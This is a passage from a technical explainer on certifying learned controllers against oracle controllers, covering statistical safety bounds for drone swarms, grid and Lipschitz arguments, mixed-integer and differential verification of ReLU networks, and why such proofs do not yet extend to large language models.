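| Safe separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
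| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

Farooq and Iqbal report that the networks' three safety figures are within 0.6 points of the model's. They also write that these differences lie within the 95% intervals, but each difference is larger than its interval, except possibly the one for collisions, where the figures are too rounded to be sure. The model and the networks therefore behave differently. All six differences favour the networks, which is reassuring, but the method does not ensure that the model will understate the networks' performance. The table covers six of the 18 properties and omits the safety properties about deadlock and staying in contact.

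### The claim about 1.68 points

The statistical summaries of the other drones contain errors, and Farooq and Iqbal try to limit the effect of these errors. They add up the collision probabilities of all the pairs, which gives a valid upper bound for the team if each pair's figure is correct. A team of seven has 21 pairs. Allowing an error of 0.08 points per pair, they calculate a worst case of 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points, and they say this leaves the total well below the 1% limit.

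The calculated collision probability for seven drones is 0.41%, and adding 1.68 points gives 2.09%, more than twice the limit. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%, which is also above the limit.

The proof also misapplies the figure of 0.08. Farooq and Iqbal obtained it by halving the data behind the summaries and measuring how far the team's total collision probability moved. It already covers all the pairs, so multiplying it by 21 counts the same error many times. The calculated probability for any one pair is at most 0.042%, about half the error assigned to it. Adding 0.08 once gives a total of 0.49%, which is below the limit, but one such experiment doesn't establish a worst case either. The conclusion is probably still right, because the seven-drone networks collided in 0.38% of simulated episodes.

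Farooq and Iqbal also describe how to calculate a cautious limit by replacing each estimated probability with a range, which they expect would raise the collision figure for five drones to about 0.8%. They have not yet done this, and the limit would still apply to the trees.

### What the tree adds

The simulation supports a certificate that doesn't depend on the trees. The stated intervals are consistent with a total of 10,000 episodes, so a collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions. The binomial formula then puts the networks' true rate below about 0.33%, with 99% confidence.

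Measuring a tree's agreement with the oracle can't give a stricter limit on the oracle's collisions than counting those collisions in the same runs. Suppose a solver has proved that the tree never collides. Every run in which the oracle collides must then contain a disagreement with the tree, so there are at least as many runs with a disagreement as runs with a collision. For the drones, counting collisions gives a far stricter limit, since nearly every episode probably contains a disagreement.

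Developers can also deploy the verified tree itself, if it performs well enough, or replay the solver's counterexamples on the oracle, as Bastani and colleagues did with the ball near the edge. Each counterexample takes one run to check and may expose a failure that random runs would take a long time to reach.

A tree can also suggest why a controller behaves as it does. Farooq and Iqbal noticed that their trees separated roles mostly by distance to the nearest target and number of drones in range, and concluded that the drones specialise by chance rather than by plan. But the trees could use only inputs that the developers had designed, none of which assigned a role, and the networks might use something else.

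### A bound at every state

The transfer becomes much stronger if developers can limit the difference between the two controllers by proof instead of by sampling. For actions that are quantities, the statement to prove is

$$|\pi(x) - \pi^*(x)| \le \eta \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ in a region } X$$

This protects rare and common states equally, because the formula doesn't depend on how often a state occurs. If the oracle provably tolerates errors up to η, as the reactor controller of Hertneck and colleagues does, then the learner is safe, and likewise the oracle is safe if the learner provably tolerates them. In either case, the guarantee no longer depends on a confidence level.

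The simplest method uses a grid. Developers compute both controllers at points a distance h apart along each axis. No state is then more than h/2 from a grid point along any axis. If the difference between the controllers changes by at most L for each unit of movement, its largest value anywhere is at most

$$\text{largest difference at a grid point} + \frac{Lh}{2}$$

L is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on steepness. Developers have to establish it by analysis, because the samples would miss a steep spike between grid points.

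Hertneck and colleagues computed their oracle's actions on such a grid, with a spacing of 0.00025, but used them for training, not for proof. The margin was 0.0051, so even if the network had matched the oracle exactly at every grid point, a proof would have required L to be below about 41. The controllers can be much steeper. The linear controller that takes over near the target changes the flow by up to 148 units per unit of state. If the oracle is about as steep just outside that region, its flow can change by 0.018 between a grid point and the corner of its cell, more than three times the margin. A proof would have to show that the network follows these changes so closely that the difference between the network and the oracle is much flatter than either controller.

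The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Each of the reactor's two variables has a range of 0.4, which gives 1,600 points per axis and a grid of about 2.6 million. (The oracle had a valid plan at 1.6 million of them.) A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions make six variables, so a grid with the same range and spacing would have 1,600⁶ points, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. At the reactor oracle's speed of 0.71 seconds per action, computing an action at each point, one after another, would take about 380 billion years.

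### Finding the largest difference exactly

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid the grid by giving a solver the formulas of both controllers. Their method works for networks built from ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number v, then outputs v if it is positive and zero otherwise. If v always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output z satisfies

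$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge v, \quad z \le v - l(1-\beta), \quad z \le u\beta, \quad \beta \in \{0,1\}$$

These inequalities force z to equal v when β = 1 and zero when β = 0. A whole network can be written as a list of linear inequalities with one β per neuron.

Some predictive controllers can also be described with switches. If the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, the best plan satisfies a known set of equations, with one switch per limit to record whether that limit restricts the plan. The solver then looks for the state x at which the network's action differs most from the predictive controller's. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ switch settings, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

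Schwan and colleagues applied this to a power converter with two state variables, a current and a voltage. They designed an oracle that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its action, and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 examples. The network's action differed from the oracle's by at most 0.073 anywhere in the region. Since this is below 0.1, under the linear model the network obeys every limit and brings the converter close to its target from every state where the oracle can. A linear controller then takes over. The tolerance was originally meant to absorb disturbances in the real circuit, and only 0.027 of it remains for them.

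A learner can be safe even if its actions sometimes differ greatly from the oracle's. For another version of the converter, the oracle had no built-in tolerance and the largest difference was 0.24, at zero current and a voltage near its upper limit. Schwan and colleagues instead used the solver to prove that the oracle's predicted future cost always falls when the learner is in control, so the learner brings the converter to its target from some region around that target. This proof uses the oracle to measure progress, so the learner doesn't have to match its actions closely. But the problem is harder to solve, and the method identifies the safe region only roughly.

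The same paper shows that it is much harder to limit the steepness of the difference between a network and its oracle than to limit its size. Schwan and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that requires both the difference and its Lipschitz constant (its maximum steepness) to be small. On another system with two variables, larger networks came close enough to the oracle for the earlier method to prove that they bring the system into the neighbourhood of the target. But the difference was generally far too steep for that method to prove that the system settles exactly at the target. A network can fit an oracle closely while making many small, steep wiggles around it.

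Both of these systems have only two state variables. In the worst case, the solver's work grows exponentially with the number of neurons and limits. The computation happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the controller down, but it restricts which controllers developers can check. The method doesn't apply to the reactor, because the reactor's equations contain an exponential and its network used smooth neurons instead of ReLUs.

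### Comparing two networks

When the oracle is itself a neural network, a solver can compare the two networks directly. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) did this for pairs with the same layout but different weights, such as a network and a compressed version with rounded weights.

Analysing the networks separately and subtracting the results works badly because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, 2.1x ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and 2x ranges from −2 to 2, so the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1. In larger networks the problem is so severe that two leading tools couldn't prove that a network equals itself. One ran for several hours before it timed out.

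ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracks the difference between them from layer to layer. If the range it computes for the output difference is too wide, it tests specific inputs for a violation, then splits the input region and repeats the analysis on the parts. It proved in less than a second that a network equals itself. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, it proved 745 of 842 properties, while no competing tool proved more than 413.

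The method depends on pairing neurons, so it suits a compressed copy, whose neurons still compute nearly the same values as the originals. A learner trained from scratch may arrange its computation differently even if it has the same layout, and a decision tree has no neurons to pair.

Later methods use the same principle but tighten the bounds. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method by Teuber and colleagues that encloses each network's possible values in a zonotope, a shape that preserves some of the relationships between values. A third zonotope encloses the difference between the two networks' values. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies a general strategy of splitting a problem into cases and discarding those it can settle.

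If the networks choose among separate actions, a small difference in their scores doesn't guarantee that they make the same choice. When every score differs by less than ε, the choices are certain to match only where the oracle's best action scores at least 2ε above the next, which is not the case close to the boundary between two actions.

Developers could still use a partial result of this kind to transfer a proof. Suppose a solver shows that a tree and its oracle choose the same action everywhere except in some disputed regions. The developers can then try to prove that the rule holds for every controller that follows the tree outside those regions, whatever actions it takes inside them. Such a proof would cover the oracle, which is one of these controllers. The tree helps because checking agreement involves the oracle at only one step, whereas proving the toy Pong rule directly for the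 network would involve 40 linked copies of it. The approach fails if a disputed region contains states where a wrong action breaks the rule.

### Which oracles allow such a proof

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that formal verification needs a function, a set of admissible inputs and a precise property of the outputs. A comparison needs two functions with the same inputs. Small ReLU networks and predictive controllers for linear systems meet these conditions in a form that solvers can handle exactly. For nonlinear predictive controllers, developers can use limits on how steeply the output changes with the input, if they can establish such limits. An oracle with privileged information doesn't fit directly, because its action isn't a function of what the learner observes. In the two-door problem, the oracle may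 open either door for the same learner observation, so a solver would immediately find the largest possible difference.

When the oracle is a person, developers can record what the person did, but they have no formula to give a solver and no proven limit on how sharply the person's actions change from one situation to another. The person may also act differently when the same situation recurs. Recordings can therefore support a statistical certificate, but not a proof about every state.

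A large language model is a function, since its weights and rules of calculation are fixed. The obstacles to proving things about it are its size and the lack of precise statements to prove. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. The model may have billions of weights, whereas the power converter's network had 100 neurons. Nobody has a formula for the set of prompts that users will write, or for a property such as "gives harmless advice".

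Formal work on large models is currently narrower in scope. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two software implementations of the same model compute the same thing, and related tools check whether a model gives the same results when developers divide its training among many processors. The two calculations in each case are nearly the same, so a tool can match them piece by piece. A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one has no such piece-by-piece correspondence to its oracle.
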